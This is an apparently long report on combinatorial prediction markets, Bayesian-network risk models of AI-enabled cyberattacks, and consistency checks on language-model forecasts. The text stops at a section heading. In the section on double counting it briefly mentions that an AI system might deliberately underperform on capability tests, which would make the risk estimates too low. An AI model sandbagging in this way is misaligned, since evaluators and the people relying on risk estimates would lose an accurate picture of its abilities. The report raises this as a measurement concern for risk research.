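The constant b sets how many points a user must risk to move a probability. With b = 100, someone who raises an event from 50% to 60% gains 18.2 points if it happens and loses 22.3 if it doesn't. A user who believes the 60% expects to gain about 2 points from this edit, while one who believes the original 50% expects to lose about 2. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule, so users expect to score best by entering the probability they believe. Users whose edits keep improving the estimates build up points and can make larger edits, which gives them more influence.

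The rule also penalizes double counting. For example, the laboratory test doubled the odds of a misaligned leading system, raising the probability from 30% to 46%. If one user has already made that edit, and another reads a news story about the same test and doubles the odds again, the market's estimate rises to 63%. Assuming 46% is right, the second user loses 6 points on average, and anyone who notices the error can expect to earn 6 points by reversing it. A personal risk model has no other users with an incentive to correct double counting.

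### Changing one conditional probability

*Combo Markets, Live!*, the Overcoming Bias post announcing DAGGRE's linked version, uses two of the site's questions as an example: whether Syria would soon use chemical or biological weapons, and whether foreign armies would soon fight there. A user who thought that chemical weapons would draw in foreign armies could assume that Syria had used them, then edit the probability of foreign fighting under that assumption.

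Here is such an edit with invented numbers and an invented third question.

- W: Syria uses chemical weapons. Its probability is 20%.
- F: foreign armies fight in Syria. Its probability is 30% given W and 10% otherwise.
- O: the oil price passes some threshold. Its probability is 60% given F and 30% otherwise.

The overall probability of foreign fighting is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 14%. A user raises the probability of F given W from 30% to 50%. The last column of the table shows what would have happened if the user had instead raised the overall probability of F to the same final value.

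| Probability | Before | After editing F given W | After editing F directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 20% | 20% | 21.1% |
| F given W | 30% | 50% | 36.6% |
| F given no W | 10% | 10% | 13.0% |
| F | 14% | 18% | 18% |
| W given F | 42.9% | 55.6% | 42.9% |
| O | 34.2% | 35.4% | 35.4% |

The conditional edit leaves W at 20%. With b = 100, the user gains 51 points if Syria uses the weapons and foreign armies fight, and loses 34 if Syria uses them and foreign armies don't fight. If Syria never uses the weapons, the user's score doesn't change. Laskey and colleagues note that the logarithmic rule is the only market scoring rule under which changing a conditional probability never changes the probability of its condition. An expert on military alliances can therefore estimate what would follow from a chemical attack without estimating how likely an attack is.

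Editing F directly instead means that foreign fighting has become more likely for some unstated reason. The probability of chemical weapons then rises to 21.1%, because fighting would be evidence that Syria had used them. The two edits give the same probabilities for F and the oil price today, but if news arrived that Syria had used the weapons, the probability of foreign fighting would rise to 50% after the conditional edit and only 37% after the direct one. A forecaster who logs only "foreign fighting: 14% to 18%" omits which edit was made, and that determines how the model responds to later news.

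### Storing the distribution in pieces

A full joint distribution doubles in size with every yes-or-no question, and SciCast usually had about 600 questions open, so the markets stored a Bayesian network instead. Laskey and colleagues show one group of 18 linked SciCast questions, on subjects such as Arctic ice, the sardine catch and a forthcoming biodiversity report. The network needs about 1,500 probabilities for this group, compared with more than 200 billion for an unrestricted joint distribution.

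The software still has to recalculate the linked probabilities after each edit. It does this with a junction tree, which groups the questions into overlapping clusters and connects the clusters without loops. Each cluster has a small joint distribution of its own, and neighbouring clusters have to agree about the questions they share. The Syrian example has two clusters, one with W and F and one with F and O:

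P(W, F, O) = P(W, F) × P(F, O) / P(F)

The conditional edit then spreads in three steps.

1. The software changes the cluster with W and F, where the probability of F is now 18%.
2. The other cluster still has F at 14%, so the software multiplies its entries with F by 18/14 and its entries without F by 82/86.
3. The probability of F and O together goes from 8.4% to 10.8%, and that of O without F goes from 25.8% to 24.6%. They add up to the new 35.4% for O.

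In a larger tree, the same correction passes from each cluster to the next. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Sun, Hanson and colleagues, 2012) works through a similar edit in a three-question test network. The edit raises the probability of one question from 58% to 72% and that of a linked question from 80% to 85%, while the condition stays at 78%.

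The computation needed depends mainly on the largest cluster, because a cluster of k yes-or-no questions has 2ᵏ entries. A thousand questions in a single chain need 999 clusters of two, or fewer than 4,000 entries. Twenty questions all linked to each other need one cluster with more than a million entries. A question must also share a cluster with all its parents, so a question with ten parents needs a cluster with at least 2,048 entries. When Sun and colleagues timed their software on random networks, increasing the number of questions from 30 to 960 made little difference to the running time. They also limited the networks' treewidth, which is roughly the size of the largest cluster. A limit of 10 caused no trouble, but performance was noticeably worse at 20.

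This limit affects what the market can express. Overcoming Bias' *We Can Do Low-Treewidth Combinatorial Prediction Markets!*, written before the linked version opened, acknowledges that people's best answers don't really fit such a sparse network. One reader replied that in a subject like US elections, where almost everything is correlated, users might add links until they ran out of capacity and end up with a very strange model. The warning is fair, since some links would be missing only because the computer couldn't handle them.

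### Which bets fit the network

A user might think that chemical weapons would raise the oil price even if no foreign army got involved. The Syrian network can't represent this belief because it has no direct link between W and O. In *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks*, Pennock and Xia (2011) worked out exactly which bets leave the structure of a decomposable network intact. In a decomposable network, any two parents of the same question are linked.

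A bet preserves the structure of such a network if and only if it passes a test for every question. Whether changing that question's answer would change the payout must depend only on the questions directly linked to it. A bet that W and O will both happen fails because whether W affects the payout depends on O, and the two aren't directly linked. Any bet confined to questions that are all linked to each other passes, including a conditional edit between two linked questions. After a bet that passes, software can update the network in polynomial time, so the work doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the network.

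Pennock and Xia also proved that even the simplest bets, those on a single question, can make a new link necessary in a network that isn't decomposable. Their proof uses two independent causes, each with a probability of 50%, and an effect with a probability of 25% if both causes happen and 50% otherwise. The effect's overall probability starts at 43.75%. If a trader raises it to 70%, the second cause then has a probability of 43% when the first happens and 50% when it doesn't. The causes are no longer independent, so the network needs a link between them, which makes the clusters larger.

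Pennock and Xia suggested handling bets that don't fit by substituting the closest distribution that does. Laskey and colleagues rejected such approximations, which could commit users to bets they didn't intend to make, and SciCast added the missing link instead.

### Adding questions and links

To add a question, the software split each existing combination of answers according to the new question's starting probabilities, which were usually equal. Because these sum to 1, the older probabilities didn't change. A new yes-or-no question could add at most b × ln 2 points to the market maker's loss, or about 69 points with b = 100.

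Writing the question took more work. According to George Mason University's *SciCast Annual Report* (2015), 36 authors supplied 713 questions in the first 11 months of the final year, and staff reviewed each one before publishing it. SciCast still had to invalidate 8% of its questions. For 25 of them, the expected data never appeared, partly because authors had based several questions on a single report. Others were badly worded or duplicated an existing question.

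Precise wording prevented at least one argument. SciCast asked when Philae, a small European lander, would land successfully on a comet, and defined success to include firing a harpoon to anchor itself. Philae reached the comet but couldn't fire the harpoon, so the staff ruled the landing unsuccessful, without significant complaints. If the staff had chosen the definition afterwards, the same probability could have referred to any landing or only to one in which the harpoon fired.

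Until the final year, users could edit conditional probabilities only along existing links. SciCast then let users add links if they used its advanced "power mode" and made a large enough edit at the same time. The minimum edit size rose with the extra computation the link would require.

Adding a link can change an old estimate even when there is no new information. Suppose F starts at 14%, W is at 20%, and the two aren't linked. A user adds the link and sets F given W to 30%. The software leaves F given no W at 14%, so the overall probability of F rises to 17.2%. If the user only meant to explain the existing 14%, they also have to lower F given no W to 10%.

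Removing links was harder still. A missing link means exact independence, so before cutting the link between W and F, someone would have to make the probability of F the same with and without W. Traders earn points by entering their beliefs, and nothing rewards them for making that change. Some may also hold bets that depend on the combination of W and F, which the smaller network can't represent. Laskey and colleagues say those bets would still pay out, but users couldn't use the points for new bets until then. SciCast never needed to delete a link, and questions dropped out of the network anyway once their answers were known.

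When people pool their estimates, the result can lose structure that they all agree on. Suppose two forecasters both think that two events are independent, but one gives each event a 90% chance and the other gives each 10%. Averaging their joint distributions gives each event a 50% chance and both together a 41% chance, when independence would require 25%. *Crowdsourcing Bayes Nets with Prediction Markets* (Twardy, 2018) cites a proof that no method of combining beliefs can preserve every independence and also meet a few other reasonable conditions.

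### How much people used the links

DAGGRE had about 100 open questions at a time and more than 3,000 participants over its lifetime. SciCast had over 11,000 registrations and 129,000 forecasts. Laskey and colleagues also ran simulated markets with more than 10,000 questions.

The network was sparse. By May 2015 SciCast had published 1,275 valid questions and created 494 links among 655 of them. Connecting 655 questions into one network takes at least 654 links, so these must have formed at least 161 separate groups, averaging at most about four questions each. SciCast kept its estimates consistent within each group but treated questions in different groups as independent.

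Conditional edits usually made up less than 5% of all edits. In April and May 2015 SciCast offered $16,000 in prizes for accuracy, open only to users who made at least a quarter of their edits conditional. Conditional edits rose from 7 a day to 66.6. New links rose from one every two days to nearly eight a day, although the contest didn't require them.

Many links carried little information. Of 340 links that George Mason University measured, only 150 had a mutual information above 0.01. For two questions at 50%, a value of 0.01 means that learning one answer moves the other to only about 56% or 57%. The strongest link joined two accidental copies of the same question. It kept their estimates consistent, but merging the copies would have been simpler.

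### Evidence on accuracy

SciCast's average Brier score was 0.267, or 0.240 on yes-or-no questions. SciCast added up the squared errors for every possible answer, so a coin-toss forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5, and 0.240 corresponds to 0.120 on the scale used for the earlier Brier scores. SciCast was 18–23% more accurate than an unweighted average of the estimates that users entered in its simpler mode. These results are good, but they can't show whether the links helped, because they only compare the market with guessing and with averaging.

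George Mason University's *SciCast Crowdsources Forecasts on Science and Technology Events and Innovations* (2014) claims that the SciCast method beat a simple average by 40% in a two-year test on geopolitical questions. This claim has the same problem. DAGGRE, the geopolitical market, had no conditional edits until October 2012, a year after it opened, so much of the advantage probably came from the market rather than from links between estimates.

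*Improving Forecasting Accuracy Using Bayesian Network Decomposition in Prediction Markets* (Berea, Maxwell and Twardy, 2012) made a more direct comparison on a single DAGGRE question, whether Greece would leave the European Union by June 1, 2012. The researchers built a small network in which Greece could withdraw or the other members could eject it. They took the probabilities of a Greek withdrawal and of a German vote for ejection from the market. They supplied the remaining probabilities themselves, such as a 90% chance that the other members would follow Germany.

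| Forecast, March 29 to June 1 | Brier score | Typical probability of exit |
|---|---|---|
| Market's direct estimate | 0.002455 | 5% |
| Network | 0.000032 | 0.6% |
| Network, limited to 1% or more | 0.000124 | 1.1% |

Greece stayed, so the lower forecasts scored better. A forecast of 0%, made without any model, would have beaten all three. The scoring rule may also explain part of the gap. With b = 100, moving a probability from 5% to 1% earns about 4 points if the event doesn't happen and loses 161 if it does, so traders have little incentive to make that trade. When DAGGRE repeated the question with a deadline of April 2013, the network was more cautious than the market. Berea and colleagues suggested that the model might be flawed, that users might have neglected the supporting questions, or that users' beliefs might be incoherent.

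Laboratory evidence is limited to small problems. *An Experimental Test of Combinatorial Information Markets* compared simple and linked markets using groups of three people with three variables and six people with eight. In *Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, Hanson (2008) wrote that laboratory experiments had confirmed that linked markets were feasible and accurate, but that larger ones still posed many open computational problems. DAGGRE and SciCast later solved enough of those problems to run at scale, but they did little to test whether linking questions makes live forecasts more accurate.

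### What one forecaster can reuse

SciCast lost its main IARPA funding in 2015. According to the encyclopedia article *SciCast*, the market was due to reopen that autumn with a new sponsor but hadn't done so by January 2016. By 2018 Twardy could offer only a small demonstration site.

A lone forecaster doesn't need the market, and for a few dozen sparsely linked questions, free Bayesian network software on an ordinary computer can do the updating. The forecaster will reach the limit of how many probabilities a person can sensibly estimate long before the computer runs out of memory. As SciCast's minimum edit suggests, it is useful to add an arrow only if it changes some probability enough to matter.

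One person can also remove a link more easily than a market can. In the Syrian example, after the conditional edit, the forecaster can remove the link by replacing the 50% and 10% for F with their weighted average, 18%. Every overall probability stays the same that day, but later news about chemical weapons will no longer affect F or the oil price, so the forecaster should record the deletion.

A forecaster can also use the scoring rule without a market, by logging each edit with its reason and scoring it when the question resolves. Suppose new evidence raises F from 14% to 18%, and a change to the model's structure later raises it to 25%. If no foreign army fights, the edits score −4.8 and −8.9 with b = 100, and the total of −13.7 is the same as the score for going from 14% to 25% in one step. One question is weak evidence, but after fifty the forecaster can add up the scores by type of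 edit and see whether the structural changes improved the forecasts or only changed them.

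## SaferAI's network models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, built nine networks smaller than SciCast's. Each estimates how much one kind of cyberattack costs per year and how much AI adds to that cost. SaferAI had nine outside experts and a language model to fill in the networks, whereas SciCast had thousands of volunteers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) presents the results. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the method in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, and hope to apply it to other dangers, including loss of control over AI systems.

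The nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Together they need thousands of estimates, so SaferAI faces the same problems as someone with a personal risk model, but on a larger scale.

### From attackers to annual loss

Every model multiplies four factors:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × loss per successful attack

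One of the nine models covers ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. The probability that an attack succeeds is itself a product of probabilities, one for each tactic the attack needs. The tactics come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 types. SaferAI leaves a tactic out if failing at it wouldn't stop the attack. Each remaining tactic either succeeds or fails, and the attack works only if all of them succeed.

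Here is the structure with three tactics and invented numbers.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Tactic 1 succeeds | 30% | 40% | |
| Tactic 2 succeeds, given tactic 1 | 50% | 60% | |
| Tactic 3 succeeds, given tactic 2 | 60% | 75% | |
| An attempt succeeds | 9% | 18% | 2 |
| Loss per successful attack | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 |
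| **Expected annual loss** | **$36 million** | **$135 million** | **3.75** |

No single factor more than doubles, but the loss nearly quadruples. Murray and colleagues divide such a rise among the factors using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change. The order affected the split of Robins's rise into inputs and structure, but it makes no difference here because the factors multiply and the calculation uses logarithms. The probability of success accounts for 52% of the rise (ln 2 divided by ln 3.75), the number of groups for 14%, and the other two factors for 17% each. A forecaster whose headline probability is a plain product of factors can explain changes in that probability the same way.

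### Benchmark results as evidence nodes

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks for AI systems. SaferAI uses two, with 40 tasks each. Cybench contains puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. In the networks, a benchmark is a node without parents, and arrows lead from it to the factors that AI might change. The node's value is the hardest task that the AI system can complete.

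The experts supply the tables for those arrows. They consider a system that can do every task up to a certain difficulty, assume that attackers have full access to it, and estimate each factor. For a tactic, they estimate the probability of success given that the previous tactic succeeded. They repeat this for five tasks of increasing difficulty. The ransomware model has ten factors, so each expert gives 50 estimates per round. Each estimate has a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between them. After a group discussion, the experts make all the estimates again.

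Software then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. An expert who gives a high value for one factor may give high values for others, and mixing experts within a run would lose that covariance.

This design makes updating easy. When a new AI system comes out, a user changes the benchmark nodes and the network selects the matching row of every table. Nobody has to estimate anything again unless the tables are out of date. However, AI systems don't solve tasks in strict order of difficulty, so turning a score such as 55% into a "hardest task" takes some approximation.

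Murray and colleagues compare three settings.

| Setting | Cybench | BountyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | AI is no use even for the easiest task considered | same |
| Current AI (October 2025) | 55% of tasks solved, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.5% solved, by OpenAI's Codex CLI |
| Saturated | AI can do even the hardest task | same |

The baseline numbers come from crime statistics, incident reports and security companies, and one specialist reviewed each model. SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities it gave one reviewer, along with the reasons for those three, to test whether he would simply accept them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one person and three numbers.

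AI systems have improved greatly since October 2025, so the middle setting no longer describes current AI.

### Results, and who estimated them

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who accepted worked only on the model of ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated AI's effect while playing the roles of five different security specialists. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

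In seven of the nine models, the expected loss is higher with the AI of October 2025 than at the baseline. The loss from phishing by amateurs increases the most. Losses rise further if AI saturates the benchmarks. No single factor is the largest contributor to the increase in every model, and the number of attempts per attacker is never the largest in any of them.

In the other two models, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the AI of 2025 appears to reduce the loss. Part of the explanation is that the language model expected AI tools to get in the way of skilled attackers. The rest comes from the method. For quantities such as the loss per attack, the software fits a distribution with this average:

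average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline loss is most likely $2 million but could be anywhere from $1 million to $20 million, with an average of $4.8 million. The language model then estimates that AI raises the most likely loss to $3 million, with a range of $2 million to $4 million and an average of $3 million. The most likely loss has risen by half, but the average has fallen by 38%, only because the second range is narrower. Murray and colleagues found that the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline it was shown, which this report calls drift. If the language model had estimated the baseline too, the same tendencies would have affected both estimates.

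The ransomware model allows a direct comparison between the experts and the language model. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than the experts'. The risk model multiplies these quantities together, so if all three were 70% lower, the expected loss would be 97% lower. The experts' figure for the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's.

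Murray and colleagues accept that the totals in the other eight models may therefore be too low. But the experts aren't a reliable standard either. One apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value a third as large, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The language model sometimes gave a lower risk for a system that could do a harder task, even though that system could also do all the easier ones. This is a small example of the inconsistency measured in the next section.

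Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### Evidence that could count twice

The most obvious danger is counting the same obstacle twice when tactics overlap. An attacker who avoids detection is more likely to succeed at nearly every step, so giving that tactic its own probability could double-count its effect. In some models, SaferAI sets the probability of avoiding detection to 100% and includes its effect in the probabilities of the other steps. It sometimes treats preparation the same way, since an attacker who fails to prepare never makes an attempt. The drawback is that the experts have to remember to include AI's help with preparation in their estimates for later steps.

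The two benchmarks may also measure largely the same ability. SaferAI links each factor to only one of them, which avoids adjusting a factor twice when a system does well on both. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues report a check in which a language model estimated AI's effect from each benchmark separately. The paired estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points, which they take as a sign that the language model is consistent. The agreement also suggests that a second benchmark would add little new evidence to a factor that already has one.

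The overlap still matters when a user is unsure how capable an AI system is. If both scores reflect one underlying ability, they rise and fall together, and treating them as independent makes the expected loss too low, as it does with the correlated steps in Carlsmith's argument. The three published settings avoid this problem by fixing both scores. For future versions, Murray and colleagues suggest adding a node for the underlying ability as a shared cause of both scores. Linking every factor directly to both benchmarks instead would require each expert to make 250 estimates for the ransomware model, up from 50.

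A benchmark result could also be counted twice, once in the experts' estimates and again when it enters the model. The design mostly prevents this because the experts' tables already include the effect of each result, so a new score selects a row and doesn't multiply anything. The baseline is less well protected, because its data cover roughly the last two or three years, when some attackers may already have used AI. Murray and colleagues reply that AI was of little use then, citing a system that solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024. That score is low but not zero, and an expert who starts from the baseline and adds the whole effect of AI will count any early use twice.

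If testers fail to bring out an AI system's full ability, or the system deliberately underperforms, its score will be too low, and so will the risk estimates from all nine models. Murray and colleagues haven't yet added the probability of this to the networks, but they expect it would outweigh every other number.

### Dependence between steps that aren't neighbours

The exact probability of a successful attack is the product of each tactic's probability given that all earlier tactics succeeded. SaferAI's experts estimate each tactic's probability given only that the previous one succeeded. Murray and colleagues justify this by noting that the attack fails if any tactic fails, but that isn't sufficient. The shortcut is exact if success at one tactic implies success at all earlier ones, or if the earlier successes don't change the next tactic's probability once the previous tactic has succeeded.

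Suppose half of all companies are careless about security and half are careful. Tactics 1 and 3 work 90% of the time against careless companies and 10% of the time against careful ones, while tactic 2 works 50% of the time against both.

(0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1) / 2 = 20.5%

An expert who considers tactic 3 given only that tactic 2 succeeded will say 50%, because success at tactic 2 is not evidence about the company. The product is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. An expert who considers tactic 3 given that tactics 1 and 2 both succeeded will realise that the company is probably careless and say 82%, which gives the correct 20.5%.

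When a tactic has alternative techniques, dependence between them pushes the error the other way. If either of two techniques is enough and each works 30% of the time, SaferAI's formula for independent techniques gives 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.09 = 51%. If both work against exactly the same companies, the true figure is 30%.

Murray and colleagues reduce the problem by fixing the type of attacker and target in each model. They also point out that the benchmark nodes account for some of the dependence between steps. Those nodes can capture dependence caused by AI's abilities, but not dependence caused by a company's carelessness. They acknowledge other gaps too. For example, a higher chance of success would probably attract more attackers, but the models don't link the two.

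They also warn that the networks can't be used to calculate every probability involving their nodes, such as how likely one tactic is to succeed given success in another. The tables are coherent, but they don't determine a single joint distribution, so these networks lack the completeness of the three-node model at the start of this report.

### Keeping a network up to date

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley propose similar networks for deciding when AI makes cyberattacks intolerably dangerous. They rely on the same kind of automatic updating as SciCast. They stress that this works only if people keep supplying evidence, and that the network's structure needs regular review as well as its numbers. If criminals adopt a new method that the network leaves out, updating the existing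 nodes won't reveal it.

They also suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observed cases. Suppose an expert gives a tactic a 20% chance of success, and the forecaster decides that this should count as ten cases, or two successes in ten attempts. If data then show that eight of 20 real attempts succeeded, the new estimate is (2 + 8) / (10 + 20) = 33%. Had the expert's estimate counted as 100 cases, it would be (20 + 8) / (100 + 20) = 23%. The method assumes that the expert hadn't already used the 20 attempts to arrive at the original 20%, because they would then be counted twice.

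### Scaling problems without a solution

A workshop of 22 specialists considered how such models could grow. Its report, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026), describes the difficulties without claiming to solve them.

The number of possible dependencies grows much faster than the number of estimates. n parameters form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five parameters have 10 pairs and thirty have 435. Most current models assume that the parameters are independent, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. Modeling the dependencies requires more estimates, and the uncertainty in those estimates may cancel out the benefit. Modeling a shared cause requires fewer. Giving thirty yes-or-no nodes one yes-or-no parent adds 31 numbers instead of 435 correlations, but it covers only the dependence caused by that parent.

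Another difficulty is that attackers and defenders respond to each other over time, but a Bayesian network can't contain loops. A modeller can get around this by copying the nodes for each period, so a ten-node network modelled monthly for a year would have 120 nodes. The alternative is to keep the network simple and revise it often, but participants doubted that the field had the resources to keep up.

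They were also sceptical of adding detail when data are scarce, because a detailed model can look more accurate while depending on more guesses. One proposal was to build several models with different assumptions and compare them. Even if their estimates of the loss differ, the same defence may reduce it most in all of them. Such agreement is weaker evidence if the models share benchmarks or a language model, because they are then less independent. Using language models as estimators is also circular, since the risk being estimated comes from the same kind of system.

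### Whether precise numbers hide ignorance

Some critics object to the probability estimates themselves. In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that probabilities of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there is no record of similar events or tested theory to derive them from. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, Lohn (2026) makes the related argument that a single probability mixes up randomness, such as how a die will land, with ignorance, such as not knowing what is on its faces.

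In Lohn's example, someone has seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. He uses two measures from Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to probability theory. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a statement, and plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. For rolling a star, belief is 1/6 and plausibility is 4/6. Someone asked for a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three faces they have seen has a star, but that answer wouldn't show how little they know.

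Lohn proposes that experts divide 100% among evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. The probability is the share for a catastrophe divided by the sum of the shares for and against, so experts with very different amounts of evidence can arrive at the same probability.

| Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
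| 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 25% | 99.7% |

The result of combining opinions depends on whether the rest of each expert's estimate is treated as ignorance or as evidence against a catastrophe. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, one common rule gives 4.2%. Another rule for this second case, which treats conflict between the experts as ignorance, gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Experts who have read the same articles need a different method, close to averaging, so that the articles aren't counted twice.

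Lohn concedes that it is an important shortcoming that the several rules give such different results, and that experts may find Belief no easier to estimate than probability. Belief also can't simply replace the probabilities in a network. In the die example, the Beliefs in "star" and "no star" are 1/6 and 2/6. Someone who sold a $1 ticket on each at those prices would collect 50 cents and pay out $1 either way, which is a Dutch book. The measures work better when reported alongside a probability to show how much evidence supports it. The imaginary cases in the Berkeley method serve a similar purpose within ordinary probability theory, because an estimate given the weight of ten cases moves much further on new data than one given the weight of a hundred.

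The modellers' main reply is that numbers make disagreements and mistakes easier to find. If one expert expects AI to double the number of attackers and another expects no change, they can see where they disagree, whereas both might accept that AI will help attackers "significantly". A prediction that losses will rise tenfold can also be shown to be wrong. The modellers add that they publish ranges rather than claim to know a single exact value.

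That reply is stronger for the baselines than for the saturated setting. Lohn himself thinks probability often suits cyberattacks, because they happen frequently enough to produce statistics, but the saturated setting describes abilities that no AI system had when the experts made their estimates. The human experts' distributions developed longer tails as the AI became more capable, as one would expect when people know less, but the language model's did not. The published ranges in the eight risk models that depend on the language model are therefore a poor guide to how much is unknown.

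SaferAI has made at least one prediction that outsiders could check. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues write that once AI saturates BountyBench, the number of attacks per criminal group should increase enough, for one type of ransomware attack, that security companies notice. They warn that the cause of the increase would be hard to establish, because AI systems and criminals' habits are changing at the same time.

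## Language models as forecasters: measuring and repairing inconsistency

SaferAI used a language model to estimate AI's effect in eight of its nine networks, and a forecaster with dozens of nodes could use one to fill them in within an afternoon. The model would probably answer each question in a separate session, without seeing its earlier answers. A person who adds one node in March and another in October is in much the same position, unless they look up what they wrote in March. In both cases, the answers can each be reasonable and still contradict each other.

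In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) measured the effect of asking related questions in separate sessions. They built 30 groups of related events from ForecastBench, a public collection of forecasting questions, and asked three language models for probabilities. When each question had its own session, more than half of the groups allowed a Dutch book for nearly every combination of language model and rule. When one session covered the whole group, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one group in 30 for Gemma 4.

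So these language models could follow the rules when they had their earlier answers to work from, but that doesn't mean the answers were better. After writing 60% for an event, a model can write 40% for its opposite by subtraction, without considering the event again.

### Five checks

A consistency check tests whether the probabilities assigned to a few logically related questions are compatible. The examples use the three-node model from the start of this report, in which transformative AI has a 60% probability of arriving by 2040.

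| Check | Condition | Answers that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Transformative AI by 2040: 60%. No transformative AI by 2040: 45%. |
| Implication (A guarantees B) | P(A) ≤ P(B) | Transformative AI by 2035: 65%. By 2040: 60%. |
| Conjunction | P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | Misaligned leading system: 18%. Misaligned leading system and a catastrophe: 20%. |
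| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | Transformative AI: 60%. Misalignment given transformative AI: 30%. Both: 25%. |
| Averaging | P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B) | Transformative AI: 60%. Catastrophe given transformative AI: 6.7%. Catastrophe without it: 0%. Catastrophe overall: 10%. |

The first three failures are easy to spot when the numbers are side by side. Spotting the last two requires multiplication, and they involve the conditional probabilities that make up most of a risk model.

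Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten such checks, including these five. To compare failures of different kinds, they calculated how much a bettor could be sure of winning from a market maker that uses the logarithmic scoring rule, as DAGGRE and SciCast did. Suppose a language model gives 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its opposite. The bettor's best move is to change them to about 0.4495 and 0.5505. With b = 1, this is the profit:

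if the event happens: ln(0.4495 / 0.5) + ln(0.4495 / 0.4) = 0.010

if it doesn't: ln(0.5505 / 0.5) + ln(0.5505 / 0.6) = 0.010

Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed if the guaranteed profit was at least 0.01. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01, which should total 1 but fall ten percentage points short, give a profit as high as 0.057 because the logarithmic rule gives a larger profit for the same gap near 0 or 1. That suits risk models, in which a move from 1% to 11% usually matters more than one from 50% to 60%.

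### Consistency and accuracy in the models of 2024

Paleka and colleagues studied whether consistency could serve as a proxy for accuracy on questions that won't resolve for years. They tested eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, on questions with known outcomes from the summer of 2024. Some questions came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and a language model wrote the others from news articles. Newer models have since overtaken all eight.

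In this table, a positive correlation means more inconsistent forecasters had worse Brier scores. The failure rates are for the questions from forecasting sites.

| Check | o1-mini's failure rate | Correlation with Brier score, forecasting sites | Correlation with Brier score, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Implication | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conjunction | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
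| Conditional | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Averaging | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The 0.92 is weaker evidence than it looks because it is the highest of 40 correlations (ten checks, two sets of questions and two measures of inconsistency) and comes from a small selection of forecasters. The choice of measure also matters a great deal. With the other measure, which is based on sampling error, the correlation for averaging on the same questions rises from 0.20 to 0.77.

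Language models that do well on one task tend to do well on others. Their error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores on the two sets of questions. Results from the ten consistency checks together had only slightly stronger correlations with the Brier scores, at 0.62 and 0.49.

There is still good reason to expect more from the conditional check than from the other four in the table. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes those four but fails the conditional check, because the probability of A times the probability of B given A is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the forecaster has also given 0.5 for A and B together.

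Paleka and colleagues then tried using the bettor's corrected probabilities as new forecasts. For each question, their software generated a related one, such as its negation, and got answers to both from GPT-4o-mini. It then reported the corrected answer to the original question. This made the forecasts more consistent on the check used for the correction, but it didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks.

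Correcting one pair at a time can also leave conflicts. Suppose a language model gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for three wordings of the same question. Correcting the first against the second gives about 0.55, and correcting the second against the third gives about 0.65, so the corrected answers still disagree. The experiment used only one cheap language model and three of the ten checks. It shows that this repair isn't enough by itself, but other repairs may still work.

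### A linear programme that covers every rule

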